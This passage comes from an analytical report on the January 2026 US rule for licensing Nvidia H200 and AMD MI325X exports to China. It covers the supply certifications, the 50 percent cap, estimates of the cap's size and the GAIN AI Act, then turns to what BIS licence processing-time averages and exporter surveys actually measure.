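A presumption of denial also deters many companies from applying, as BIS's estimate of 100 more applications under the new policy implies. Processing times exclude these companies, although some would have needed long reviews. Suppose ten companies apply under a presumption of denial and their reviews take 60 days each. After the policy changes, another 100 apply, with more complicated cases that would have taken 150 days each under either policy. The average rises from 60 days to about 142, but no review has become slower. Anyone comparing averages before and after January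 2026 could mistake this change in the pool of applicants for an effect of case-by-case review.

Statements from exporters and officials about H200 reviews are inconclusive. Nvidia told Huamani and Rugaber that "the review and licensing process spanned more than half a year". That is consistent with the argument, but Nvidia did not say how much of that time went to fact-finding or whether it was describing a single application. BIS had approved some H200 and MI325X sales by May 11, less than four months after the rule took effect.

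Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections. If their account is right, the agencies disputed these applications, but the disputes did not always delay approval.

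Even if case-by-case review takes longer, it would barely change BIS's average processing time for all exports. Adding 100 applications that took 300 days each to the roughly 30,500 from 2025 would raise the 62-day average by less than one day. The new policy could have a larger effect only indirectly, for instance if licensing officers put other applications aside to work on the case-by-case ones.

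## The test of sufficient US supply and the 50 percent cap

Two of the nine certifications limit how many chips an exporter can send to China. Under the US supply test in paragraph (ii), exports must not delay US customers' orders or take foundry capacity away from US users. Paragraph (iii) contains the 50 percent cap. An exporter must meet both supply conditions and the cap, so the strictest of the three limits how much it can ship.

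None of these limits bans larger sales outright, because BIS can still grant a licence despite the presumption of denial. The administration can also change the rule or approve exports above the cap, as Janet Egan and James Sanders note in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

### No delay to US orders

The exporter must certify, with supporting data, that exports under the licence "will not be filled if doing so would result in any delay" to US orders. The condition applies to each delivery, not just to supply on the day BIS decides. A licence for 100,000 chips therefore sets an upper limit, and the exporter has promised to send fewer, or none, if US customers would otherwise receive their orders late. BIS's processing times do not include any resulting wait, because it comes after the decision.

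The promise covers "existing or new orders", so it protects a US customer who orders after BIS has granted the licence. It also covers all of the exporter's advanced-node integrated circuits, not just the model bound for China. The EAR's definition includes logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre processes or more advanced ones. A delay to a US order for B200s could therefore stop a delivery of H200s to China, and as the promise is worded, a delay to one for Nvidia's gaming processors could too.

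Other parts of the wording narrow the protection:

- The customer must be in the United States and use the chips there. An order from a US cloud company for its data centre in Ireland does not count, and neither does an order from an allied country.
- The exporter may take "normal lead times" into account. If US customers usually wait six months, a delivery after six months is not late. The rule does not define a normal lead time, and lead times grow when chips are scarce.
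- The promise concerns orders for the applicant's own products. Nvidia would have to consider its whole order book, but a distributor applying in its own name could argue that only orders placed with the distributor count.

The condition also covers delay but not price. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), the research firm TechInsights expected Chinese demand to compete directly with existing customers and perhaps let Nvidia raise its prices. If a US startup never places an order because the new price is too high, the export has not delayed an order.

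The rule gives a US customer no procedure for complaining that its order is late because of exports to China. Only the exporter is likely to know that those exports caused the delay.

### No diversion of foundry capacity

The exporter must certify that making the chips for China will not divert foundry capacity that "would otherwise be used" to make chips of a similar or more advanced node for US users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and a node is a generation of manufacturing process.

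This promise also covers other companies' products, whereas the promise about orders covers only the exporter's own. Its wording would apply if Nvidia took production at TSMC that would otherwise have gone to AMD's chips for US data centres. Nvidia can show from its own records how much capacity its H200s use, but it can hardly show what TSMC would have made instead, because only TSMC sees all its customers' requests. Reviewers therefore have to judge a claim about what would have happened without the exports, and the exporter has only part of the evidence.

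The condition mentions only foundry capacity. High-bandwidth memory comes from memory manufacturers such as SK Hynix and Micron, so a shortage of it may not count as diversion. A shortage can still matter under the no-delay condition if the use of memory in chips for China delays a US order.

### What the cap counts

In its introduction to the January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the cap in units. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may be no more than half of the shipments to customers for use in the United States. Paragraph (iii) compares aggregate TPP instead. For a single model, the two methods agree because every chip has the same TPP, which cancels out:

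(chips exported × TPP) ÷ (US chips × TPP) = chips exported ÷ US chips

At the cap, China and Macau would have received one third of all the chips shipped to the two markets together.

The methods can give different results if an exporter combines models. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 100,000 units each of two chips in the United States, one with a TPP of 15,000 and one with a TPP of 5,000. It wants to send only the stronger chip to China.

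| How BIS applies the cap | Maximum number of the stronger chip |
|---|---|
| To each model separately | 50,000 |
| To both models together, by TPP | 66,666 |
| To both models together, by units | 100,000 |

Counting by TPP at least stops the manufacturer from using sales of weak chips to export an equal number of strong ones. But paragraph (iii) refers to "the same advanced computing commodities", which it identifies by five technical specifications, and this favours a separate cap for each model. The counterargument is that separate caps would leave the reference to TPP with no effect, and lawyers generally avoid such readings.

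The two sides of the comparison also cover different periods. US shipments count from the model's commercial launch to the date of the application. Later US sales do not raise the cap for that application, so the exporter has to file a new one to count them. Exports to China have no stated start or end date, and the paragraph does not limit them to the applicant's own exports. The word "aggregate" suggests that BIS should add up all exporters' past and future shipments of the model to China.

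### A worked calculation

Because an exporter has to satisfy every limit at once, the permitted volume is the smallest of four numbers:

permitted volume = min(R, D, F, C)

- R is the number of chips the exporter requests.
- D is the number it can deliver without delaying a US order.
- F is the number its suppliers can make without diverting foundry capacity from US users.
- C is the room left under the cap, which is half of US shipments minus exports so far, and never less than zero.

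The figures below are illustrative. A manufacturer has shipped 1,000,000 chips of one model in the United States and exported 400,000 to China, and it applies to export another 445,000. In the first two rows, D and F are large enough not to affect the result.

| Situation | US shipments | Cap | Already exported | Room under the cap | Permitted volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
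| New application after 50,000 more US sales | 1,050,000 | 525,000 | 400,000 | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Any export would delay a US order | 1,050,000 | 525,000 | 400,000 | 125,000 | 0 |

The exporter must supply evidence that its exports will stay within the cap, and it has none for the 445,000 chips it originally requested. BIS could approve a smaller quantity, such as 100,000, but it would not have to. It could instead review the whole application under the presumption of denial.

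A late US order does not necessarily stop all exports. Suppose BIS has approved 125,000 chips, and over the next three months the manufacturer can deliver 150,000 and owes 90,000 of those to US customers. It can send 60,000 to China, and the other 65,000 have to wait. If US customers then order more, the wait grows, although the licence still shows 125,000.

### Four hard cases

The rule leaves several common situations open. BIS could read it strictly or leniently in each of them.

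| Situation | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|
| All advanced foundry capacity is sold out | No exports, since any capacity used for China could have served a US user | Exports can go ahead if US orders arrive within current lead times |
| Finished chips sit in inventory | Exports only if the chips were not made for China and no US customer is waiting | Exports can go ahead, since they need no further capacity |
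| US sales of an ageing model stop | The cap stops growing, and new production for China competes with newer chips | Half of all past US sales stays available, and no US customer is waiting for the model |
| Two exporters apply on the same day | Both requests count against the same remaining room | BIS compares each request separately with the chips already exported |

When capacity is sold out, whether production for China passes the test depends on what "diverted" means. Making H200s for China on a TSMC line takes capacity from a US customer waiting for B200s if the line could make those instead, but not if it was reserved for H200s long ago and cannot be switched in time. The strict reading, which treats any line that could serve a waiting US customer as diverted, fits the words "would otherwise be used" well, but it would have blocked nearly all new production for China in the early 2026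 market. BIS expected the policy to attract more applications, so it presumably thought some exports could qualify.

The foundry condition restricts the use of capacity "to produce" chips for export. A manufacturer that made chips for US customers and failed to sell them did not divert capacity to exports. It is less clear how BIS should treat chips built for China while the manufacturer waited for a licence. They are already in inventory when BIS decides, but making them may have displaced US orders. Under a lenient reading, a manufacturer could avoid the condition by producing the chips before applying for a licence. A strict reviewer would ask when the chips were made and for whom.

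For an ageing model, the wording supports the lenient reading of the cap. The count of US shipments starts at launch and never falls, even after US customers have thrown their chips away. Under the cap, a manufacturer with 1,000,000 past US sales and no exports could send 500,000 chips to China years later. The supply test is harder to satisfy because it also protects US orders for newer models.

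Suppose US sales are 1,000,000 chips and exports so far are 400,000, which leaves room for 100,000 under the cap. Two distributors then apply at the same time to export 100,000 each. If BIS approves both because neither has shipped anything, total exports would reach 600,000, or 60 percent of US sales. The requirement that aggregate exports "will be" within the cap favours counting the requests together, but the rule does not specify whether BIS should split the remaining room, favour the earlier registration or choose the safer buyer. Unused licences raise the same problem. BIS licences normally last four years, so an unused one could take up part of the cap for much of that time.

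### How scarce the supply is

Evidence from the start of 2026 suggests that the US supply test, read strictly, would have been very hard to meet. The H200 uses TSMC's four-nanometre process and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. According to CNAS, Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, depend on the same infrastructure. TSMC's chief executive had already described its advanced-node capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

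Memory was scarce too. CNAS reports that SK Hynix, with about 60 percent of the market for high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output through 2026. Micron had also committed all its production for the year and could meet only half to two thirds of its core customers' demand. An H200 contains six stacks of this memory and a B200 contains eight, so the stacks in four H200s would be enough for three B200s.

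CNAS concludes that exporters could not credibly certify that sales to China would leave US supply unaffected. The shortages are a strong argument against producing new chips for China, but a weaker one against selling chips already in stock. The argument is weaker still if BIS accepts long waits as normal lead times. CNAS also estimates that US purchases of H200s had largely levelled off as buyers moved to newer chips. That makes a shortage of H200s less likely, but the test also protects buyers of the newer chips.

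Nvidia's plans changed during the year. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the company said it was going ahead with H200 production for Chinese customers. IAPS took this as a sign that Nvidia could easily supply as many chips as the cap allows. But being able to make that many chips does not show that Nvidia could do so without displacing US orders.

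According to *U.S. Weighs 75,000-Unit Cap on China AI Chips*, a summary of other reports by the aggregator Particle.news, Nvidia had moved TSMC capacity away from H200s by about March. Nvidia's chief financial officer said approvals had brought in minimal revenue and the company still did not know whether it could ship to China. If the report about capacity is right, TSMC can switch at least some production between H200s and other chips. Switching production back to H200s for China could count as diversion if the other chips were for US users.

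AMD has less effect on the total. CNAS estimates that all sales of AMD's MI325X amount to the computing power of 97,000 H200s, about a twentieth of its estimate for the H200.

BIS nevertheless approved exports, but this does not establish that it accepted a lenient reading, because the certifications are due before export, not before approval. Deliveries are better evidence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that a limited number of H200s reached China for ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. The exporter must have supplied the certifications by then, unless BIS waived them. However, the chips may have come from inventory, so the deliveries do not show how BIS treats new production when capacity is sold out.

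### The estimate of 900,000 chips

Analysts often put the cap at about 900,000 chips. Egan and Sanders calculated this figure for CNAS the day after the rule took effect, using estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power. BIS did not publish the figure.

Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation, mainly H100s and H200s, by the end of 2025. Since H200s went into commercial use only in the second quarter of 2024, CNAS assumed that 2 million of the 4.3 million were H200s. It added AMD's MI325X, converted into H200s by computing power, and assumed that 85 percent of the total went to users in the United States:

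2,000,000 + 97,000 = 2,097,000 H200-equivalents

2,097,000 × 0.85 ≈ 1,780,000 in the United States

1,780,000 ÷ 2 = 890,000 under the cap

The H200 alone accounts for 850,000 of these. CNAS compares the total with its estimate of China's own 2026 production, equivalent to 390,000 H200s.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of H200s. With 1.5 million instead of 2 million, the same calculation gives about 680,000, and with 2.5 million it gives about 1.1 million. BIS should know the true number from Nvidia's applications.

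CNAS based the 85 percent on Epoch AI's estimates of computing power, not on sales records. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and all other countries except China had 11.5 percent. Excluding China, the US share is therefore 74.4 ÷ 85.9, or 86.6 percent, which CNAS rounded down. Using the unrounded share would raise the cap to about 908,000. A larger error could arise if the US share of H200 purchases differs from its share of AI computing power.

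CNAS's lower estimate also depends on a guess that the government would license only the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips subject to the 25 percent tariff. If BIS licensed the weaker qualifying chips too, including the H100, CNAS estimates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s.

Later accounts repeat the estimate with fewer qualifications and do not independently confirm it. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* gives 890,000 "GPUs" (graphics processing units, such as the H200) and bases the figure on US sales "last year", although the cap counts sales since launch. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, uses 900,000 and credits CNAS.

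An MI325X has about 1.3 times the TPP of an H200, so CNAS's total in H200-equivalents corresponds to slightly fewer actual chips, roughly 881,000. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), exporters had requested 3.4 million AI chips for China and BIS had approved more than 879,000. CNAS's inputs are so rough that the close match could easily be a coincidence, so it is only weak evidence that BIS stopped approving sales at the cap.

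The administration has also considered a limit for each buyer, which is not in the January rule. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that officials had discussed 75,000 chips per company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same limit. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia they wanted twice that many, according to PC Gamer's *In yet another twist in the US China chip export fiasco*. Under that limit, it would take at least twelve buyers to reach 890,000. By August, ByteDance and Tencent were understood to be allowed up to 100,000 chips each, according to James.

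### The GAIN AI Act

Before BIS wrote the US supply test, Congress had considered a stronger priority for US buyers. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, in 2025, and the Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored it. It would amend ECRA to require a certification from companies that want to export advanced chips to countries of concern. The law firm Baker Botts, in a note on Mondaq, lists two of its elements:

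- The exporter has offered US buyers a right of first refusal, meaning the chance to buy the chips before a foreign customer can.
- It has no backlog of US requests and does not expect the export to create one.

The January rule is weaker on both points. Exporters must avoid delaying US buyers' orders, but they do not have to offer those buyers chips. They may also have a backlog if customers receive their chips within normal lead times. Suppose Nvidia has 30,000 chips on order from US customers and will deliver all of them on schedule. It could meet the no-delay condition but might fail GAIN's certification, depending on how officials defined a backlog. A manufacturer whose production is sold out a year ahead would almost always have orders waiting, so GAIN could block most of its sales to China.

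Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the GAIN AI Act, describes the bill in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* as requiring companies to fill US purchases before selling advanced chips to countries of concern. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that the bill would restrict even older chips that pose no threat to national security. That objection is weaker if the bill's aim is to protect US supply, because older chips can use the same scarce memory and factories as newer ones. But it is stronger for old chips already in stock that no US customer wants.

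The White House opposed the bill, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate still included it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which passed 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House version of the defence bill did not include it. Members of both chambers introduced GAIN as a separate bill that autumn, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*. In December, two people familiar with the negotiations said they did not expect the provision to be in the final defence bill, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

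Congress has since turned to other chip bills. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, named three for the next defence bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. GAIN was not among them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. The main one, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would not give US buyers first refusal on H200s, so their priority over Chinese buyers still depends on the January rule.

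## What the published processing times measure

An exporter whose chips meet the supply conditions still needs a decision from BIS, and BIS publishes little about how long its decisions take. Its annual reports give one average for all the items it licenses, which was 62 days in 2025. More than half of the chip and technology exporters who answered a survey in early 2026 reported averages above 180 days. These figures can both be accurate because they cover different applications and BIS's average leaves out undecided applications.

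### The official averages

The table's figures for fiscal 2022 come from the *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2022* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The figures for fiscal 2020 and 2021 come from *Export enforcement measures see big jump*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS counts an application as processed once it has approved it, denied it or returned it without action.

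| Period | Applications processed | Average days | Approved | Returned without action | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2020 | 37,895 | 23 | 86.3% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| Fiscal 2021 | 41,446 | 26 | 86.0% | 12.3% | 1.7% |
| Fiscal 2022 | 40,765 | 37 | 87.2% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 38 | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| Calendar 2024 | – | 60 | – | – | – |
| Calendar 2025 | about 30,500 | 62 | – | – | – |

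The average rose in two jumps, from 26 to 37 days in fiscal 2022 and from 38 to 60 days between fiscal 2023 and calendar 2024. Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told Congress in March 2024 that review times were still increasing, particularly for electronic components and other technologies bound for China, according to Nextgov's *Export control agency lacks funding and tech to manage its workload* (2024). Every figure in the table predates the January 2026 rule, so case-by-case review of the H200 cannot have caused the rise.

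BIS took longer in 2025 even though it processed fewer applications. Its total was about 20 percent below that of fiscal 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter of July 29, 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that it was also about 20 percent below the average for 2019 to 2023. Volumes had grown in earlier years, from 24,782 applications in fiscal 2013, according to GAO, to about 34,200 in fiscal 2019. The 2019 number follows from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export enforcement measures on the rise*, which puts the fiscal 2020 total 10.8 percent higher.

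The row for 2024 has a gap because the 60-day average appears only in BIS's report for fiscal 2025, which gives it as a comparison, without the number of applications. In her letter, Warren was still asking BIS for its 2024 annual report.

ECRA requires BIS to report to Congress by December 31 each year on the preceding fiscal year (October to September), including its processing times, according to the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress* (2020). But BIS's report for fiscal 2025 gives processing times by calendar year. As a result, no published average covers October to December 2023, the first months after BIS tightened its chip controls. The 2025 average also includes that autumn's 43-day government shutdown, which a fiscal 2025 average would have left out.

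Small differences between these averages mean little. BIS and its officials gave three figures for 2022: 37 days in the annual report for the fiscal year, about 40 days in Estevez's testimony on the same fiscal year, and 43 days for the calendar year. These figures span six days, which is more than the increase from 60 to 62 days. A change in the reporting period is unlikely to explain the much larger increase from 38 to 60 days.

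The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also did not specify in its fiscal 2023 report whether its average includes days when the 90-day clock is stopped, though it wrote that the average includes review by the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. In the contested H200 timeline above, the exporter waits 199 days, of which only 73 count towards the limit. BIS compares its 62-day average with the 90-day limit. If the average includes stopped days, this comparison makes BIS look slower than it is under the rules. If the average excludes them, exporters wait longer than 62 days on average.

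### What the average covers

AI chips account for a very small part of BIS's licensing. In fiscal 2023, 12,328 of the 37,943 applications concerned "600 series" items, which are less sensitive military goods, such as aircraft parts, that the State Department used to license. Another 6,107 concerned firearms and related items. Together, these two categories made up 49 percent of applications. BIS approved 92 percent of the 600 series applications, and US exports of 600 series items were highest, by value, to Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom.

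BIS's annual reports give no processing time for chips or any other class of item. Some figures by destination exist, though none is recent:

| Destination | Period | Average days | Average for all destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 2021 | 27 | 26 (fiscal 2021) |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | 22 | 43 |
| China | Fiscal 2022 | about 77 | about 40 |
| China | 2022 | about 90 | 43 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the figures for Taiwan and, a year later, the United Kingdom in statistical reports on US trade with each. Estevez gave the 77 days for China in written testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of licensing, gave the 90 days, according to UrduPoint's *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*.

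Rozman Kendler also said that applications for China made up about 13 percent of the total that year, which is enough to work out the average for everywhere else:

(43 − 0.13 × 90) ÷ 0.87 ≈ 36 days

In 2022, applications for China accounted for 13 percent of cases and 27 percent of total processing days, so they took about two and a half times as long as the rest on average. This was before most of the rise in the average time for all applications.

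An older report shows how strongly the mix of cases affects the average. In fiscal 2002 BIS took 11 days on average for applications that it decided alone and 44 days for those it referred to other agencies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2002*. It referred 86 percent of them, so the overall average was about 39 days:

0.86 × 44 + 0.14 × 11 ≈ 39

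If BIS had referred only half of its applications, the average would have been about 28 days, even if no one had worked faster. The 2002 result also shows that the fiscal 2023 average of 38 days, which critics of BIS often use as a baseline, was not new. The exceptional years were 2020 and 2021, when the averages were 23 and 26 days.

A large change in a small group of applications can have little effect on the overall average. The Operating Committee reviewed 446 disputed cases in fiscal 2022 and 614 in fiscal 2023, an increase of 38 percent. The average processing time for all applications rose by only one day, because fewer than 2 percent of them went to the committee.

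Could a change in the mix explain the rise since 2023? Suppose exporters simply stopped filing the easiest applications, and BIS handled all the others at its old speed. In fiscal 2023 the applications it decided had taken about 1.44 million days in total (37,943 × 38). Even if the 7,400 or so that disappeared by 2025 had taken no time at all, the average for the remaining 30,500 would have been

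1,440,000 ÷ 30,500 ≈ 47 days

The actual average was 62 days, so the loss of easy cases explains at most nine of the 24 extra days. The other 15 must come from slower reviews, a larger number of difficult applications, or both. BIS would have to publish figures by item and destination before anyone could separate these causes.

### The 76-day figure for chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip makers' trade group, has calculated an average processing time of 76 days for chip licences. Bloomberg reported the figure in an article that the trade newspaper Transport Topics republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That headline can easily lead readers to take 76 days as the usual wait for an AI chip licence.

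The SIA's figure comes from its members, which include Intel, AMD and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. They reported how long they had waited in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The exports included both older and cutting-edge chips. The figure excludes sales to China, where reviews had long taken more time.

A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that chip exports to allies need a licence only if the chips could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a US blacklist. If so, the 76-day figure covers an unusual set of sales, which might well need more attention than most exports to allies. The period was unusual too, because BIS had paused its licensing for part of it.

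BIS took an average of 22 days to process licence applications for the United Kingdom in 2022, across all goods. The average of 76 days for allied countries suggests that delays in 2025 went well beyond China, although part of the difference may come from comparing chips with a mix of goods that included many aircraft parts.

*BIS Best Data Practices*, a guide from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives 79 days as the average processing time in fiscal 2022, but BIS's own figure was 37 days. The passage concerns licences for China, for which Estevez reported 77 days, so CSET probably used an average for China without labelling it as one.

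### Two surveys of exporters

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the US-China Business Council each surveyed exporters in 2026. Each received 31 usable responses, but they reached different industries and asked about time differently.

| | CSIS | US-China Business Council |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Route to respondents | Three technology trade associations, including the SIA | The council's own flash survey |
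| Industries | Two thirds semiconductors | Mainly technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare |
| Question about time | The company's average review time | How long the company's licences have been pending |
| Main result | 56 percent reported averages over 180 days | 66 percent had licences pending for at least three months |

CSIS asked each company for one response, from its head of trade compliance or someone in a similar post. Forty-one people started the survey, and ten stopped after the opening questions. Of the remaining companies, 94 percent had more than 500 employees, and 77 percent had dealt with BIS for over ten years, so beginners' mistakes are unlikely to explain many of their long waits.

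A third of the companies reported average reviews of 300 to 390 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within 90 days. Seventy-eight percent said reviews had become longer over the past 12 months. All these percentages are consistent with 27 answers, in which case "56 percent" means 15 companies and "a third" means nine.

So few companies answered that one company's answer can change a result by almost four percentage points. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' press release *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* puts the share above 180 days at 58 percent and the share above 300 days at 31 percent, while CSIS's published report puts them at 56 and 33 percent. These differences are about as large as the effect of one company's answer.

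CSIS also found a median review time of 210 days for the 20 companies that named China as a primary market and 135 days for the seven that did not. With only seven answers in the second group, one different reply could have changed its median considerably. CSIS did not ask for separate review times by destination, so the 210 days cover everything that the 20 companies export under licence, including sales to allies, and may understate the wait for China alone. The 135-day median is still more than twice BIS's overall average.

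CSIS acknowledges that companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond to the survey, and that it could not verify respondents' answers. The associations that distributed the survey also lobby on export controls, but CSIS says they did not fund or design it or see the results in advance.

The US-China Business Council's respondents also had a stake in the subject, since the council represents companies that do business with China. Zheng describes the survey only briefly, and some of its charts show 20 or 21 answers instead of 31. Review times were the most common complaint, raised by 95 percent of companies, and 71 percent had experienced delays with licences for China.

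The council's 66 percent is a share of companies, and it would be a mistake to read it as a share of applications. Suppose that one application in twenty waits more than three months, and that each company files 20 of them. If the waits are independent, the share of companies with at least one long wait is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64 percent, close to what the council found, although 95 percent of the applications went faster. The example shows only that the result does not reveal how common long waits are. A company with one stalled licence and a company with fifty count the same.

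Most companies (56 percent) told the council that comparable licences took one to three months before the second Trump administration. That fits the official averages of 77 and 90 days for China in 2022, which lends some support to the respondents' memories. Even if none of the companies that did not respond had the one-to-two-year waits mentioned earlier, roughly ten companies did, and BIS's average does not show those waits.

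### How a 62-day average and 200-day waits can both be true

An average of 62 days can describe very different experiences. Suppose BIS decides 90 applications in 40 days each and another ten in 260 days each:

(90 × 40 + 10 × 260) ÷ 100 = 62 days

If 100 applications take an average of 62 days, the median, or middle value, could be 40 days while ten applications take more than eight months. BIS would publish the same average if it decided all 100 in exactly 62 days. CSIS's medians don't show how times vary across applications either, because they describe the middle company in a group and count every company equally, whether it files five applications a year or five hundred.

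The slow applications in this example would also make up a much larger share of the queue on any given day than of all applications. Each slow application waits 260 days and each quick one 40, so with a steady flow of applications the slow ones are 2,600 ÷ 6,200, or 42 percent, of the queue. A survey about pending licences, such as the council's, will therefore find a higher share of long waits than a survey about all the licences companies applied for in a year.

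**Different kinds of cases.** The surveyed companies mostly sell technology, and many sell it to China. BIS's average mixes their applications with those for rifles and aircraft parts. A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. Assume that China still accounts for 13 percent of applications, as in 2022, that these now take 210 days, and that all others still take 36:

0.13 × 210 + 0.87 × 36 ≈ 59 days

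The result is close to BIS's averages for 2024 and 2025, so waits of seven months for China are arithmetically compatible with the official figure. This does not prove that China explains the whole increase. Judging by the SIA's 76 days, some exports to allies seem to have slowed as well, and the calculation treats CSIS's 210 days, a median of company averages, as an average of applications.

Companies with long delays have more reason to answer a survey about delays, which probably pushes the survey results up. Selection also affects BIS's figure because, as CSET notes, companies that expect a refusal rarely apply. If long waits lead exporters to give up on difficult sales, BIS's average leaves out those applications and could fall even as the controls become harder to satisfy.

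Returned applications also lower the official average. BIS returned 4,998 applications without action in fiscal 2023, and each counted as processed. If the exporter resubmits, one long wait enters the average as two shorter ones.

**Pending applications.** BIS can calculate a processing time only for an application it has decided. Suppose exporters file 100 applications on the same day. BIS decides 80 of them in 30 days and holds the other 20. The average for decided applications is 30 days, and it stays at 30 however long the 20 wait. If BIS releases them all on day 330, the average becomes

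(80 × 30 + 20 × 330) ÷ 100 = 90 days

The average triples on the day the waiting ends. While exporters were waiting, it gave no sign of a problem.

A hold can even make BIS look faster. If the 20 difficult applications would normally have taken 100 days each, the average without a hold would have been 44 days. Holding them lowers the published average to 30 days until BIS decides them. If BIS starts a hold in one year and ends it in another, it looks faster in the first year and slower in the second.

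BIS could reduce this distortion by grouping applications by filing date in its reports. In the example, it had decided 80 of the 100 applications by day 30, so the median wait for the whole group was 30 days whatever happened to the rest. Reporting that half took 30 days or less, and that 20 percent were still open after 300 days, would give exporters a much better idea of what to expect than a single figure of 30 or 90 days.

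A rising average could therefore mean either that BIS has become slower or that it has decided its oldest cases. The applications released in 2024 and 2025 could include many from earlier years, but BIS has published nothing about their age.

### How many applications are waiting

BIS does not publish the number of pending applications, but Little's law offers a way to estimate it. The law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, applies to any queue that is stable over time:

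number waiting = arrivals per day × average wait in days

If ten people an hour enter a shop and each stays for half an hour, there are on average five people in the shop. BIS does not report how many applications arrive, so the estimate has to use the number it processes:

Fiscal 2023: 37,943 ÷ 365 × 38 ≈ 3,950 applications

Calendar 2025: 30,500 ÷ 365 × 62 ≈ 5,180 applications

By this estimate, the queue grew by about 31 percent, although BIS processed a fifth fewer applications. The same method gives a queue of about 2,380 applications for fiscal 2020, 2,950 for fiscal 2021 and 4,130 for fiscal 2022.

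The estimate is reasonable if BIS decides about as many applications as it receives and nearly every application eventually gets a decision. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose exporters file 100 applications a year, and BIS decides 80 of them in 30 days each and never decides the other 20. The published figures, 80 applications and 30 days, would give an estimate of about seven pending applications every year, but there would actually be about 27 after one year and 47 after two.

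The error can also go the other way. When BIS clears a backlog, the number of decisions and the average processing time both rise, so the estimate rises while the queue shrinks.

Some evidence suggests that BIS's queue was not stable in 2025. Two people familiar with the data told Bloomberg that the number of processed licences fell by roughly 25 percent that year, while the person familiar with BIS's operations said that applications fell by 15 percent, according to Transport Topics. A 25 percent fall to 30,500 means that BIS processed about 40,700 applications in 2024. If it also received about 40,700 that year, then:

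Received in 2025: 40,700 × 0.85 ≈ 34,600

Received but not decided: 34,600 − 30,500 ≈ 4,100

On these assumptions, the queue grew by about 4,100 applications during 2025. Little's law instead implies that it shrank, from about 6,700 in 2024 (based on 40,700 applications and an average of 60 days) to 5,180 in 2025.

The calculation from applications received is more persuasive because it does not assume that the queue was stable, and it includes applications that BIS was holding. However, its two percentages come from anonymous sources, and BIS has not published the number of applications it received in 2024. The queue would have grown in 2025 if that number was above about 35,900. That seems likely, since Estevez put the workload at more than 40,000 a year in March 2024. The figure of 5,180 is therefore probably too low for the end of 2025.

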